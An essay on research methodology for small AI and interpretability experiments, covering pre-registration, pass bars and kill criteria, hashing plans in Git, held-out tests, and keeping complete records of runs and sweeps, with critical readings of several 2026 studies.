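Following a plan should be easier in a small AI project than in psychology, where researchers deviate partly because participants drop out, misunderstand instructions or turn up in smaller numbers than expected. A small AI project can register its analysis script and run it unchanged. Its seeds and prompts also remain available throughout the experiment, although runs do crash.

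A registration's time stamp proves much less for an experiment on a small model than for a psychology study. A psychologist who registers a study in March and recruits participants in April can hardly have known the answer in March, but a researcher with a small model can run the experiment 40 times, pick the version that works, register it and run it once more. Vaccaro's registration template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis. Researchers can lie in their answers, but making a false statement on a public record is riskier for them than not mentioning the trials.

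*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* avoids the problem by tying the registered test to a model that nobody can run yet. The paper tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, in two tasks with no real effect to find. One was to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. The other was to say on which of two ordinary days a person had eaten fewer calories. A combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In the paper's own registered test, six of seven false effects disappeared. The median wait for a new model was about 10 days.

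This is good evidence for running a fresh test, but weaker evidence that the test needs a new model. In the calorie task, about 24% of all valid combinations met the threshold for a false effect. Those that met it on one model met it again on the next 27% of the time, barely more often than a combination picked at random. So many of the false effects were probably noise, which new data on the same model might have exposed just as well. A project that trains its own networks can get a fresh test without waiting, by registering first and then training new ones.

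### Cheap experiments and exploration

Some researchers think that pre-registration makes no sense when experiments are nearly free. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who argue that the high fixed cost of studies with people makes it hard to search for a favourable result, so pre-registering such a study is a meaningful commitment. They see little benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Another worry is that researchers who have to defend a hypothesis before each run will explore less, when some of the most interesting findings about AI models came from exploring without a plan. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance that favours mandatory pre-registration, cites evidence from other fields that the practice adds stress and lengthens projects, although the researchers who used it still recommended it.

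Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments take few resources, because researchers can then easily search for a result without the paper showing that they did. Reviews of existing medical studies are a precedent. Reanalysing published data takes very few resources, yet researchers now widely endorse registering such reviews because reviewers have so much freedom in choosing which studies and outcomes to include. A team that finds something unexpected can still publish it as exploratory and register a follow-up.

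Vaccaro's reply holds for published claims but not for screening experiments. In the invented project, registering all 120 combinations would take far longer than running them, and most of the plans would be for ideas the team drops the same day.

### Deviations and the severity of a test

A more philosophical objection concerns what registration tells the reader about how hard a test was to pass. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, distinguishes two meanings of "severe". For the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. For Karl Popper, severity depends on how much more probable the hypothesis makes the evidence:

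severity = p(e | h and b) / p(e | b)

Here e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. Suppose background knowledge alone gives a 10% chance that removing layer 3 will halve a model's accuracy, and the hypothesis raises the chance to 90%. The severity is then 9, whether the researcher thought of the hypothesis before or after the run.

Rubin accepts that a precise plan helps on Mayo's account. If a team registers three tests at the 0.05 level and reports only the one that passed, readers can calculate from the plan that the real chance of at least one false positive was 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. On Popper's account the plan adds nothing, because the formula doesn't include the history of the hypothesis.

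Rubin then argues that pre-registration doesn't help even with Mayo's version if the team may depart from its plan when the data justify it, as most advocates of pre-registration allow. If the study were repeated many times, each new sample might prompt a different sensible change, so nobody can say how often the whole procedure would pass a false hypothesis. A registered study with flexible rules would then be no easier to evaluate than an unregistered one.

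This is a serious problem for a study that took a year to run, but a small AI project can usually get round it. If the team discovers that its metric breaks on some prompts, it can register a corrected plan and follow it exactly on fresh prompts, which takes a few minutes of computing. It can also write foreseeable changes into the plan. Vaccaro gives the example of a rule that lengthens the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. Because the rule is part of the procedure, the team can simulate how often the full procedure gives a false positive. When a team deviates from its plan and can't rerun the test, Rubin is right that the advertised error rate no longer applies. The plan is still useful because readers can see what changed, but they can't tell from it how much the change matters.

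Popper's version is harder to use in interpretability than it looks, because people rarely know how probable the evidence would be without the hypothesis. For example, few would have guessed that a probe on a network with random weights could classify film reviews better than chance. The team can estimate that probability with a negative control, which it needs whether or not it pre-registers anything.

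### Registered results that conflict

Maziarz argues that even if every team wrote a complete plan and followed it exactly, the literature would still fill up with contradictions. Journals prefer results that differ from those they have already published, and many results depend on small design choices. Each team therefore has a reason to register a design that it expects to produce something new, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". The field as a whole then tries one analysis after another, even though no team breaks a rule.

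Interpretability looks especially exposed to this. If two analysts each registered a different specification from Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, followed it exactly and both obtained a circuit, they would contradict each other 73% of the time. Pre-registration stops a team from choosing a specification after seeing the results, but it doesn't make any specification more trustworthy.

The best reply is to register more than one specification. A team can list the models, prompts and metrics it considers defensible, commit to running all of them, and fix a rule for combining the results, such as the share of specifications that must agree. Vaccaro recommends this, and Maziarz lists multiverse methods among the reforms that might do more than registration alone. Psychologists can analyse one dataset in many ways but can rarely repeat the experiment under every reasonable design, whereas teams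 working with a small model often can. Two teams may still disagree about which choices belong on the list, but readers can see what those choices are.

### Held-out test sets

Machine-learning researchers often think they solved this problem decades ago. They fit models on training data, choose between them on validation data, and measure the chosen model once on untouched test data. In public competitions, the organisers keep the test answers secret, which is a stronger guarantee than a pre-registered promise.

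Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, acknowledge that testing on data not used in training guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples. But many researchers hold their own test data and can reuse it. If someone sees a disappointing test score, adjusts the model and tests again, the second score is no longer a fair estimate. Researchers may also tune their own method for weeks but the methods they compare it with for only an afternoon.

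A test set also doesn't stop researchers from changing the question they set out to answer. Hofman and colleagues describe attempts to predict how often people will share a social-media post, based on who wrote it. A model can predict whether a post will get at least 10 shares with nearly 100% accuracy, because few posts do. The same kind of model explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. A researcher who tries both tasks during training can publish the first as a success without misusing the test data.

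Their remedy is a two-part registration. Before training, the researcher fixes the question, outcome, data split, metrics and methods for comparison. After validation but before the test, the researcher records the final model and its settings, says whether anyone has already looked at the test data, and lists any changes to the first part. This leaves the researcher free to experiment with models between the two parts.

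Jessica Hullman and her colleagues tested a pre-registration protocol with six PhD students, who each had a 90-minute session to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to a definite choice of variables or metric. Asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data, although they had just used a protocol designed to prevent this. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure. The study shows that people are tempted to reuse test data, but it was small and had no comparison group, so it doesn't establish that registration removes the temptation. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the study, Hullman calls the protocol "still an honor system". She also mentions a participant whose earlier work on the behaviour of transformers would have been hard to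 pre-register because it was exploratory.

Some experiments have no obvious test set. Vaccaro points out that when researchers write their own prompts to study how a model behaves, the experiment is itself the evaluation. Circuit research is an intermediate case, because new prompts can show whether a circuit was fitted to the old ones but not whether the analyst tried four metrics and reported the most favorable one.

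### Registered reports and the pace of AI

Registered reports have the best evidence behind them, but AI researchers have barely used them. Some years ago, Gundersen surveyed the 20 top-ranked AI journals in AI Magazine and found that 18 encouraged authors to share code and data, but none of the 20 offered registered reports.

Registered reports are hard to fit into AI research. They need two rounds of review, but AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, most of which have one deadline and one round. The field also moves fast, so a team may lose its claim to a new idea while referees discuss the plan. Much of the work is exploratory and has no hypothesis to register.

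Gundersen takes these difficulties seriously but cannot make a case against the format. His reasons are that most papers at the leading AI conferences report experiments (81% in his earlier survey) and that journals have no annual deadline. This is persuasive for a large study whose answer will still matter next year, but the delay is far too long for a ten-minute test on a small model. For such a test, a public registry entry keeps some of the benefit.

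### A registry for AI safety experiments

Negative results would be more useful if other teams could find them. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a post from an AI safety training programme, proposes a shared registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the outcome. Researchers could see what others had tried and avoid repeating it. Automated researchers might one day read thousands of entries and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

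The proposal also lists problems with a registry. A badly run attempt that fails is almost no evidence against an idea, so competent people would have to review the entries, and they may have better uses for their time. Some safety work is private. Some results could be dangerous to publish, and a registered study that never appears might itself reveal information. Writing up failures takes effort and earns little credit. The author concludes that a registry probably isn't a very good idea, given its drawbacks and chance of success, and suggests cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results or public encouragement from well-known researchers.

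Those doubts seem right for a field-wide registry, but a single team may be able to get much of the benefit by keeping its own. Lu keeps an append-only catalogue, in which nobody deletes old entries, and AI agents check new ideas against the project's past attempts and the earlier work that previous agents noted there. The people who maintain the catalogue also save time by using it, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's goodwill. It can still contain badly run tests, so a team that publishes its catalogue should say which failures it trusts.

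### Which tests to register

A workable rule for a small project is to log every exploratory run and register every test that a published claim will depend on. In the invented project, the team logs all 120 combinations. If three hypotheses look promising, the team writes a registration for each, states in it how many settings the screen covered, and tests the hypotheses on fresh prompts or newly trained networks. The extra work takes perhaps an afternoon.

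A prediction recorded in version control is enough for decisions inside the team, such as whether to spend another week on an idea. If people outside the team will rely on the claim, the plan should go into a public registry. A registered report makes sense when a negative result would be as valuable as a positive one and there is time to wait for peer review.

If someone has already looked at the confirmatory result, even briefly, the test belongs in the log as an exploratory run, and the team needs new data for the registered test. A team without time for a registered test can still publish the finding, as long as it calls the result exploratory.

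## Writing a prediction and fixing it before the run

A registration should be exact enough that a stranger could run the test and say whether the prediction came true. Interpretability claims rarely start out that way. Suppose the two researchers in the invented project have finished their screens and want to confirm that "layer 3 matters for arithmetic". Almost any result would fit this claim, because disabling any layer of a small network does some damage. Pressed for details, they say that without layer 3 the network can still add 23 and 45 but gets 27 and 45 wrong, apparently because it no longer carries the one. A test could contradict that, and their entry might look like this:

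| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network needs layer 3 for carrying, but not for the rest of addition |
| Prediction | Replacing layer 3's output with its average lowers accuracy more on sums with a carry than on sums without one |
| Primary metric | The gap: the drop in accuracy on sums with a carry minus the drop on sums without, in percentage points, on 1,000 unseen sums of each kind |
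| Pass bar | An average gap of at least 30 points over five networks, and at least 15 in each |
| Kill criterion | An average gap below 5 points ends work on the idea |
| Controls | A random disturbance of the same size at layer 3 must give an average gap below 10 points; replacing layer 3's output with itself must change nothing |
| Allowed configurations | One: layer 3, average taken over 1,000 training sums, exact-match accuracy, the code version saved with this plan |
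| Seeds | Networks trained from seeds 101 to 105, none used before |
| Exclusions | If an undamaged network scores below 99%, use the next seed from 106 up and report the exclusion |
| Decision rule | Controls behave and the gap reaches the bar: prediction met. Controls behave and it doesn't: prediction failed. A control misbehaves: inconclusive |
| Pilot history | 20 hypotheses screened on one network under six settings each; for this one, the gap ranged from 8 to 45 points across the six |

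The claim and the prediction have separate lines because one claim can support many predictions, and if a prediction fails, the team still has to decide what to do with the claim. *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers*, an April 2026 blog post with a template, estimates that the first registration takes 30 minutes and later ones take 10.

### The metric and the pass bar

The entry names one primary metric because a team that measures five can usually find one that improved. In Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, researchers state the primary outcome, the statistical test and the threshold. If a second language model grades the answers, they also record the grading prompt, the grader's exact version and a procedure for handling refusals.

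The team should work out how often luck alone would reach the pass bar. In the calorie task of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, a false effect meant that a model picked the second of two ordinary days as lower in calories for at least 53% of people, when the true rate was 50%. With 100 people, a fair coin would do as well with probability

P(X ≥ 53) = Σ C(100, k) / 2^100, summed over k from 53 to 100, ≈ 0.31

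The threshold of 53 was deliberately low to pick up small shifts, and the paper notes that a conventional 5% test would need 59. But a team that used 53 as the threshold for a published claim would wrongly confirm nearly a third of its false hypotheses.

In the layer-3 entry, random variation in which sums the researchers draw would move one network's gap by roughly two points, so it could hardly produce a 30-point gap. A bigger risk is that any damage to the network hurts sums with a carry more than sums without one. The researchers include the random disturbance to check this.

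Some success criteria require a method to work in every condition. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026), a company's study of its own software for keeping chatbots calm under provocation, required the software to help in every pairing of a reply-writing model with a judging model. It helped in 15 of 16 pairings, and Sharma reports the criterion as missed. Such a criterion is easy to check but can be stricter than it looks. A method with a 95% chance of success in each of 16 independent conditions would succeed in all of them only 44% of the time.

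### Numerical bars for circuits

Most claims about circuits have no pass threshold. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that a statement such as "this head is an induction head" is meaningful but gives a sceptical reader no way to tell a discovered mechanism from a story fitted to noise. If the researcher fixes a number in advance and the result misses it, they can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker one that fits.

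McCann set four bars for an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets:

- The explanation's output probabilities must differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on average, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
- Its weights must match the network's with a mean squared error below 0.001, after allowing for rearrangements that don't affect the output.
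- Its predictions of what happens when someone replaces a component's activation must correlate with the measured effects above 0.99.
- Its predictions of what happens when someone removes a component must do the same.

The argument is good, but McCann's own results show how a precise threshold can end up testing nothing. The network missed the threshold on output probabilities, at 0.000174, and passed the other three. McCann acknowledges that those three passes were trivial. The "explanation" was the trained network itself with labels added, so its weights matched by construction. For the effects of components, the original plan had named a fast gradient-based method as the predictor, and the correlation between its predictions and the measurements ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. McCann kept the threshold at 0.99 but switched to a method that could not fail it, because its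 predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity. The correlation rose to 0.9996.

The bars became real tests when McCann used the explanation of one network to predict the behaviour of four others trained from different seeds. Three of the four passed the bar on output probabilities, but all four failed the other bars, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69 and weight errors more than 260 times the limit. These failures led to the paper's main finding, that such networks compute much the same function in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation.

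The paper reports a change to the training penalty as its only deviation from the plan, but it also describes a new predictor, a different way of building the explanation and a test sample one-tenth the planned size. A registration therefore has to specify both the predicted number and how the team will compute it. Before fixing a pass threshold, the team should describe a plausible result that would miss it. If nobody can think of one, the threshold should be listed as a check on the code.

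### Kill criteria and controls that must fail

*Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* gives a template that includes a pass bar, which is the result that counts as success, and a kill criterion, which is the result that ends the experiment. Its example tests a method for compressing a language model's weights separately for each task, such as code or maths. The prediction is that the compressed weights will have at least 15% less error than under a single compression used for all tasks, so the pass bar is an error below 0.85 times that of the single compression. The kill criterion is met if the new method does worse for any of the 12 combinations of layer and weight type. The researcher can then retry the idea only after writing and locking a new plan.

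According to the post, people running long experiments are tempted to wait and see. It describes an idea that looked marginal on 4 layers and failed badly on 16, where a kill criterion of this type ended the work. One noisy result among the 12 combinations can also end work on a good idea, so a rule this strict suits a team with many other ideas to try.

The template's most useful feature is its "trap cells", conditions whose correct outcome the researcher knows beforehand. Two of them must give poor results. The first replaces the directions that the method learned with random ones, and if the results are nearly as good, the learning added nothing. The second tests the compression fitted to code on maths data, and vice versa, and if nothing gets worse, the tasks didn't need separate compressions. The third tests the uncompressed model, which must show almost no error. If it shows more, the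 measuring code is broken. If any trap gives the wrong outcome, the experiment is inconclusive, however good the main result looks.

The method must also beat the best of ten random compressions of the same size by more than 10%. This is stricter than comparing it with their average, and it suits a researcher who may have tried several versions of the method. The template asks for 100 samples per dataset, but the post says elsewhere that the random baseline became stable only after an increase from 100 to 1,000. A researcher can use a short pilot to find how many samples are needed before locking the plan.

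A control is only worth registering if its result could count against the claim. An untrained network is a good negative control for many probes, but it would be useless for the layer-3 entry. It can't add, so damaging it can't lower its accuracy, and the gap would be close to zero whether or not the claim was true.

### Configurations, exclusions and pilot history

The line for allowed configurations keeps a team from choosing a setting after seeing the results. Vaccaro asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and the limits on answer length and retries. For a model that runs on a company's servers, the entry also needs the date of access, because the company may change the model without changing its name. For a downloaded model, it needs the exact checkpoint (the saved set of weights) and any rounding of the weights to save memory. A team that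 wants to test several prompts or models lists them all here, because reporting all three models it committed to is far more convincing than trying six and reporting only the three that worked.

Exclusions need the same care, since dropping a few unfavorable runs can make a failed prediction look correct. The preregistration for *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* required repeating an unreadable answer once, dropping it if the repeat was also unreadable, and discarding a model's results if more than half of its answers were invalid. One of the 20 models gave no usable results in either task, and the rule already covered its exclusion, so no one had to make that decision after seeing the results.

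A team should choose a decision rule it is willing to follow. Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, tested whether reorganising 709 pages of notes would let an AI agent answer questions more cheaply without answering them worse. An AI judge graded the answers, and Cochran graded a sample as a check. Under the plan, Cochran would revise the grading rules and regrade everything if their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was below 0.60. Kappa was 0.23, but Cochran kept the original grades, disclosed the deviation and added further analyses. One reason Cochran gave was that most answers scored near the top of the scale on two of the four criteria, which lowers kappa even when graders mostly agree. That is a fair point, but Cochran could have considered it before the run and chosen a better measure of agreement.

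Readers can see from the pilot history how much searching came before the prediction. Vaccaro stresses that trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't misconduct, but it makes a false positive more likely because the researcher may have chosen the prompt that gave the expected answer. The layer-3 entry gives the range as 8 to 45 points, so readers can see that 45 was the best of six and that the gap will probably shrink. Vaccaro's template ends with a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun.

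### Ways of fixing the text

Outsiders also need to know that nobody changed the plan after the result came in. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a different string.

*Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* stores the plan's hash inside the plan. Before each experiment, a few lines of code recompute the hash and stop the run if it doesn't match the stored one. This catches accidental and impulsive changes, which is enough because the post is about researchers deceiving themselves. It doesn't stop a determined researcher from lowering the passing threshold, rerunning the script and pasting in the new hash. The check also covers only the plan, so the experiment's code could compute a different metric without triggering it.

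A hash is much stronger evidence when someone else holds it. If the team emails it to a colleague or posts it publicly before the run, any later change to the plan can be detected, and the plan can stay private. This also works for material a team can't publish. Cochran withheld the 40 questions and their reference answers but registered their hashes, so anyone who later receives the files can check that they are the originals.

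Git, the most widely used version-control software, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash computed from its contents and the previous commit's hash. Altering an old plan therefore changes the hash of every later commit. But if the only copy is on the author's laptop, the author can rebuild the whole history and nobody else will have the old hashes to compare. Commit dates also prove little, because Git takes them from the computer's clock and lets the user set them by hand.

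Pushing the commit to a hosting service puts a copy on someone else's computer. The commit still carries the date from the author's machine, but the service may record when it arrived, and people who download the project have a copy to compare. The owner can usually overwrite or delete the public version, so a pushed commit is most convincing if an outsider or a web archive saved it before the run.

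An external registry dates the prediction and prevents the author from editing it. A researcher could still register many versions privately and reveal only the one that came true. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* describes two defences against this: AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate entries, and OSF eventually makes every registration public.

Registering a plan can also lock in a mistake. Cochran locked the final plan in Git on 3 July 2026 but accidentally uploaded an old draft when registering it on OSF the same day. The draft called for three runs of each question under each condition, or 1,440 in total, while the final plan called for two, or 960. Someone who read only the registration would therefore think that 480 runs were missing. The draft also lacked the section on the pilot that explained the reduction. OSF doesn't allow changes to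 a registration, so Cochran put the correct plan on the linked project page and disclosed the mismatch. The error probably didn't harm the result, because the hypotheses and main analysis were the same in both versions and fewer runs made the main test harder to pass.

A sensible routine for a small team is to push the plan and code together, quote the commit's hash in the registry entry, then download the registered file and compare it with the committed one before starting the run. This comparison takes a minute and would have caught Cochran's error.

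### Ways of keeping the test unseen

These methods show that a text existed by a certain date, but they don't rule out that the team had already run the experiment. The team therefore also needs a test whose result it could not have known.

A held-out split takes the least work, as long as nobody looks at the held-out cases early. Where prompts are easy to write, the team can write new ones after each failure. After Sharma's software mistook apologies for continued hostility, the corrected version was tested on apologies with wording the study had not used before.

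Fresh seeds provide a stronger test for a team that trains its own networks, because each seed gives a new network and the finding has to hold in all of them. Naming the seeds in advance stops the team from picking the best five out of fifty. It doesn't prove that the team hasn't already seen the results, since training five tiny networks may take an afternoon. One way to prevent this is to commit to seeds that nobody can know yet, such as numbers from next week's lottery draw.

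A prediction about an untrained network is more convincing if training is slow or someone else is doing it. If the team registers a prediction about a model that will take two weeks to train on a shared cluster, they can use the cluster's records to show that training began after the registration.

The strongest form of pre-registration uses a model that another company has not yet released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* sets out four steps: settle the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, wait, and run it on the first eligible release. The definition of "eligible" has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could accept or reject models to suit the prediction. The paper's registration, dated 25 March 2026, covered general-purpose chat models from four companies and excluded small and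 special-purpose versions. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.

In both tasks, about three-quarters of the false effects disappeared on the next model, but there were few cases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (54% to 88% for spotting AI-written reviews and 58% to 84% for comparing calories). At least 60% disappeared even if a researcher deliberately registered the prompt and settings with the largest false effect on the current model, or those that had produced a false effect on the most models so far. To check that the protocol doesn't hide real effects, the paper resampled the calorie data so that the second day really was lower for 55% to 95% of people. The next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model.

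Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect under at least one of the 11 combinations. Waiting for a newer model is not enough, because a researcher who hasn't committed to one combination can search the combinations again.

The protocol has limited use in interpretability. Companies often release a model without its weights, so outsiders can't patch or ablate it. A claim about layer 3 of one network also doesn't give a definite prediction for a network with more layers, unless the plan includes a rule for finding the matching layer. If the prediction then fails, the original finding may have been false, or the two models may work differently.

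### 29 predictions about sign errors

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) is one of the more thorough registered studies in interpretability, with a held-out split and plans frozen in Git. It examines a common mistake in long calculations, where a language model writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, but does everything else correctly. The researchers looked for the layers that write the wrong sign, then tested whether they could flip a wrong minus by subtracting a "minus" direction from the activations at those layers.

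The study tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, finding determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrating by parts. The team used 1,000 discovery cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass thresholds, and held out another 2,253 for the tests. Between 31 August and 15 September, they froze six plans, one for each model and an extra one for Llama on integration. They committed each plan with the held-out cases and the chosen layers, and pushed the commit before running that model's held-out cases.

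The team made six predictions for each of five models, including that the wrong sign would appear late in the network and that steering would flip errors while a random direction of the same size would not. They withdrew the pass bar for one Gemma prediction on the day they froze Gemma's plan, before measuring anything, and disclosed this as the only edit. Of the remaining 29 predictions, 23 passed.

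The team predicted that steering would flip at most 10% of the errors in Phi, the smallest model, even though the wrong sign appeared late in Phi at least as consistently as in any other model. Steering flipped 6 of 145, or 4%. In the other four models, it flipped between 24% and 93% of the held-out errors with a wrong minus, depending on the model and task. Teams seldom register a prediction that nothing will happen, and a broken method would also produce that result. Here, the success on the other models shows that the method could have worked.

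Many of the other criteria were easy to meet. Thirteen of the 29 required only a sign, an ordering or a steady trend. In Llama, for instance, the effect of subtracting the direction had to have the right sign and grow with the dose. Doubling the dose almost exactly doubled the effect, from −0.86 to −1.72, as expected when subtracting twice as much of the same direction in the last layer, so the growth requirement added little. In Gemma, at least 5% of errors had to flip, and 27% did. In Qwen, the wrong sign had to emerge late in at least 60% of cases, and it did in 61.2%, one case more than required.

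The scoring was also a little generous. Phi's timing prediction missed the bar on one of its two tasks but counts as passed because Phi's plan pooled the tasks. Mistral had the same split result, and it counts as a near-miss. Agarwal and colleagues set the bar for steering Llama after freezing its plan, and they label it exploratory but still include it in the 23. Leaving it out and counting Phi's timing as a miss gives 21 of 28. But the headline count leaves out the extra Llama plan, which met 11 of its 12 bars, so the overall result hardly changes.

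The team says that later plans used lessons from earlier models to set sensible pass criteria, and defends this as replication. This doesn't spoil the test for any one model, since nobody had seen that model's held-out results. But the forecasts for the five models aren't independent, and a team that learns what usually happens can set criteria it expects to meet. The scores show no sign of this. The plans for Llama and Qwen, which were frozen first, passed 11 of 12 predictions, while those for Gemma, Mistral and Phi passed 12 of 17 and relied more on numerical thresholds. Gemma's plan missed four of its five predictions.

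The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the team chose Gemma's layers. The main text says the team used the discovery data to choose layers 58 and 60, but the appendix on registration says the frozen layers were 55 and 58, and that layer 60 stood out only in the held-out data. The paper's stronger steering results for Gemma, such as 17 of 41 held-out determinant errors flipped, come from layers 58 and 60. If the appendix is right, the team used the held-out cases to help choose the layers it then tested on those same cases, so these results are exploratory. Readers can check the commit of 13 September, which should list the chosen layers.

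## Recording every run and every sweep

Most small experiments leave no record comparable to the sign-error study's dated commits. A run takes two minutes, and a week later nobody remembers whether the result came from layer 3 or layer 4. A run record prevents this by storing one run's configuration, code version, output and final status.

### What goes into the record

A good record lets a stranger repeat the run without asking the team anything. This one comes from the invented project and covers the third of the five networks in the registered test of layer 3:

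```
run:           H07-conf-103, attempt 2 (attempt 1 crashed, out of memory)
purpose:       H07 (layer 3 and carrying), registered test, network 3 of 5
started:       2026-12-01 14:02 UTC, ran for 3 min
code:          commit 4f1c9e2, no uncommitted changes
configuration: h07-resolved.yaml, all 61 settings (hash b81d...)
model:         add2-seed103, final checkpoint (hash 77ac...)
prompts:       1,000 sums with a carry, 1,000 without (hashes 09fe..., c350...)
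seeds:         training 103 (initial weights and data order)
software:      Python 3.12.4, PyTorch 2.9.1, full package list saved
hardware:      one NVIDIA RTX 4090, TF32 off
intervention:  layer 3 output replaced by its mean over 1,000 training sums,
               separate mean for each token position
metric:        exact-match accuracy; gap = drop with carry - drop without
threshold:     at least 15 points in each network
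result:        with carry 99.6 -> 41.0, without 99.8 -> 75.4, gap 34.2
outputs:       runs/H07-conf-103/ (every answer, error log)
fate:          finished
```

The code entry has two parts because researchers often change a line and run the program without committing the change. The recorded commit then differs from the code that produced the result. The launch script can save the uncommitted changes with the record or block the run until someone commits them.

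A resolved configuration lists every setting with the value the run used. The researchers may have chosen eight of the 61 values here, while software libraries supplied the rest as defaults. The model and prompts have hashes because a file's contents can change while its name stays the same.

The record of an interpretability run also includes the layer, token position, kind of ablation, metric, threshold and prompt set. Without the token position, "replaced by its mean" is ambiguous, since a researcher can average over the whole text or separately at each position. The record also includes the four accuracies behind the gap, so anyone who prefers another metric can compute it without rerunning the experiment.

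It helps if software can tell when two runs share a configuration, so Marin, a project that trains language models in public, computes a hash of each configuration. According to Marin's *Lazy artifacts*, the hash includes the model architecture, hyperparameters and dataset versions but leaves out storage paths and hardware, so moving a run to another machine doesn't make it a new experiment. That rule is sensible for spotting duplicates, but the record still needs the hardware, because the type of GPU (the graphics chip that does most of the computing) can change the result.

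In Marin's system, if someone edits a configuration but keeps its old version label, the software logs a warning and returns the stored output of the old configuration. A researcher who misses the warning could attribute an old result to the new settings.

### How runs disappear

Most missing runs are lost through ordinary habits rather than deliberate hiding, and each habit leaves a sign that a reader or colleague can look for.

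| How it happens | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a notebook cell and reruns it, overwriting the output | The numbers beside the cells skip or run out of order, or no saved cell produces a published figure | Run tests from a script that writes to a new folder each time, and keep notebooks for plotting |
| Someone deletes crashed runs | Run numbers have gaps, often at one end of a setting's range | Never reuse a run number, and keep the error message |
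| A library update changes a default | The same command gives a new number, and the package lists differ | Save the resolved configuration, fix the library versions, and repeat one old run after each update |
| Someone stops a sweep when a result looks good | The runs cover only the start of the list, and the published run is often the last | Fix the number of runs first, then finish them or mark the rest "not run" |
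| Someone swaps the metric | Early records lack the published metric, or the records hold five metrics and the paper has one | Save the raw answers and compute every metric for every run |

Deleting the records of crashed runs can bias the results, because crashes often depend on the settings. If training fails at the three highest learning rates and someone deletes those records, the method looks more robust than it is.

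Swapped metrics are harder to spot because the published number is correct. If the raw answers were saved, a reviewer can compute the other metrics in minutes.

Settings can also change during a run. While training its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin added a filter against sudden large updates at around step 72,200, then accidentally switched it off for a few thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000. The team says the lapse may have worsened the instability that followed. A record of only the launch configuration would have missed both changes.

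### Sweeps with a fixed number of cells

A sweep is easiest to check if the team declares it as a grid before starting. The invented project's screen has 20 hypotheses and six settings, so the launching script can write an empty record for each of the 120 cells before the first run. Each cell is later marked as finished, crashed, stopped or not run. Without the grid, nobody could see that a run was missing. Mahale's grid worked this way, so readers can calculate how many cells the crashed search objective left empty (2,640).

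The planned count matters even if the team stops early in good faith. Suppose a hypothesis is false, each of six settings has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the settings are independent. A team that tries them in turn and stops at the first success gets a false positive with probability

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

That is the same chance as if it had run all six and picked the best. But if the lucky pass came on the second setting, the log contains only two runs, and a reader who counted them would calculate the chance as 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

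Some search programs choose each new combination of settings based on the results so far, so the team can't list the combinations in advance. The team can still fix the number of trials, the range of each setting and the program's seed before the search starts.

Counting runs is not the same as counting tests. All 20 hypotheses in the screen concern one trained network, so a single training run serves 120 tests. Each record therefore needs a link to every hypothesis the run served, and the number to report is the number of pairs of hypothesis and configuration. A short script can produce a summary like this one, again invented, for the analysis runs:

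| Hypothesis | Cells planned | Runs started | Runs crashed | Cells with a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H07 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| H12 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| H15 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| None given | 0 | 14 | 1 | – |

H07 is in order because two runs crashed and the team repeated them. Someone abandoned H12 halfway. H15 has five more runs than cells although nothing crashed, so somebody reran finished cells, and the team should record whether this was because of a bug or a disappointing number. The 14 runs without a hypothesis may be harmless checks of the code, or they may belong to a 21st hypothesis that nobody wrote down.

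### Choosing a tool

Plain files in version control are enough for a project with a few hundred runs. The launching script writes one small text file per run, which includes the hashes of any large outputs stored elsewhere. Anyone can still read the files in ten years, and pushing them to a host gives them the same protection as a registered plan. Plain files don't provide live curves, though, and searching tens of thousands of them is slow.

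Tracking services such as MLflow (open source) and Weights & Biases (commercial) collect settings and metrics during a run and plot them side by side. They save a lot of work in big sweeps. But the team can delete runs from them, so a project that relies on one should regularly export the list of runs to version control.

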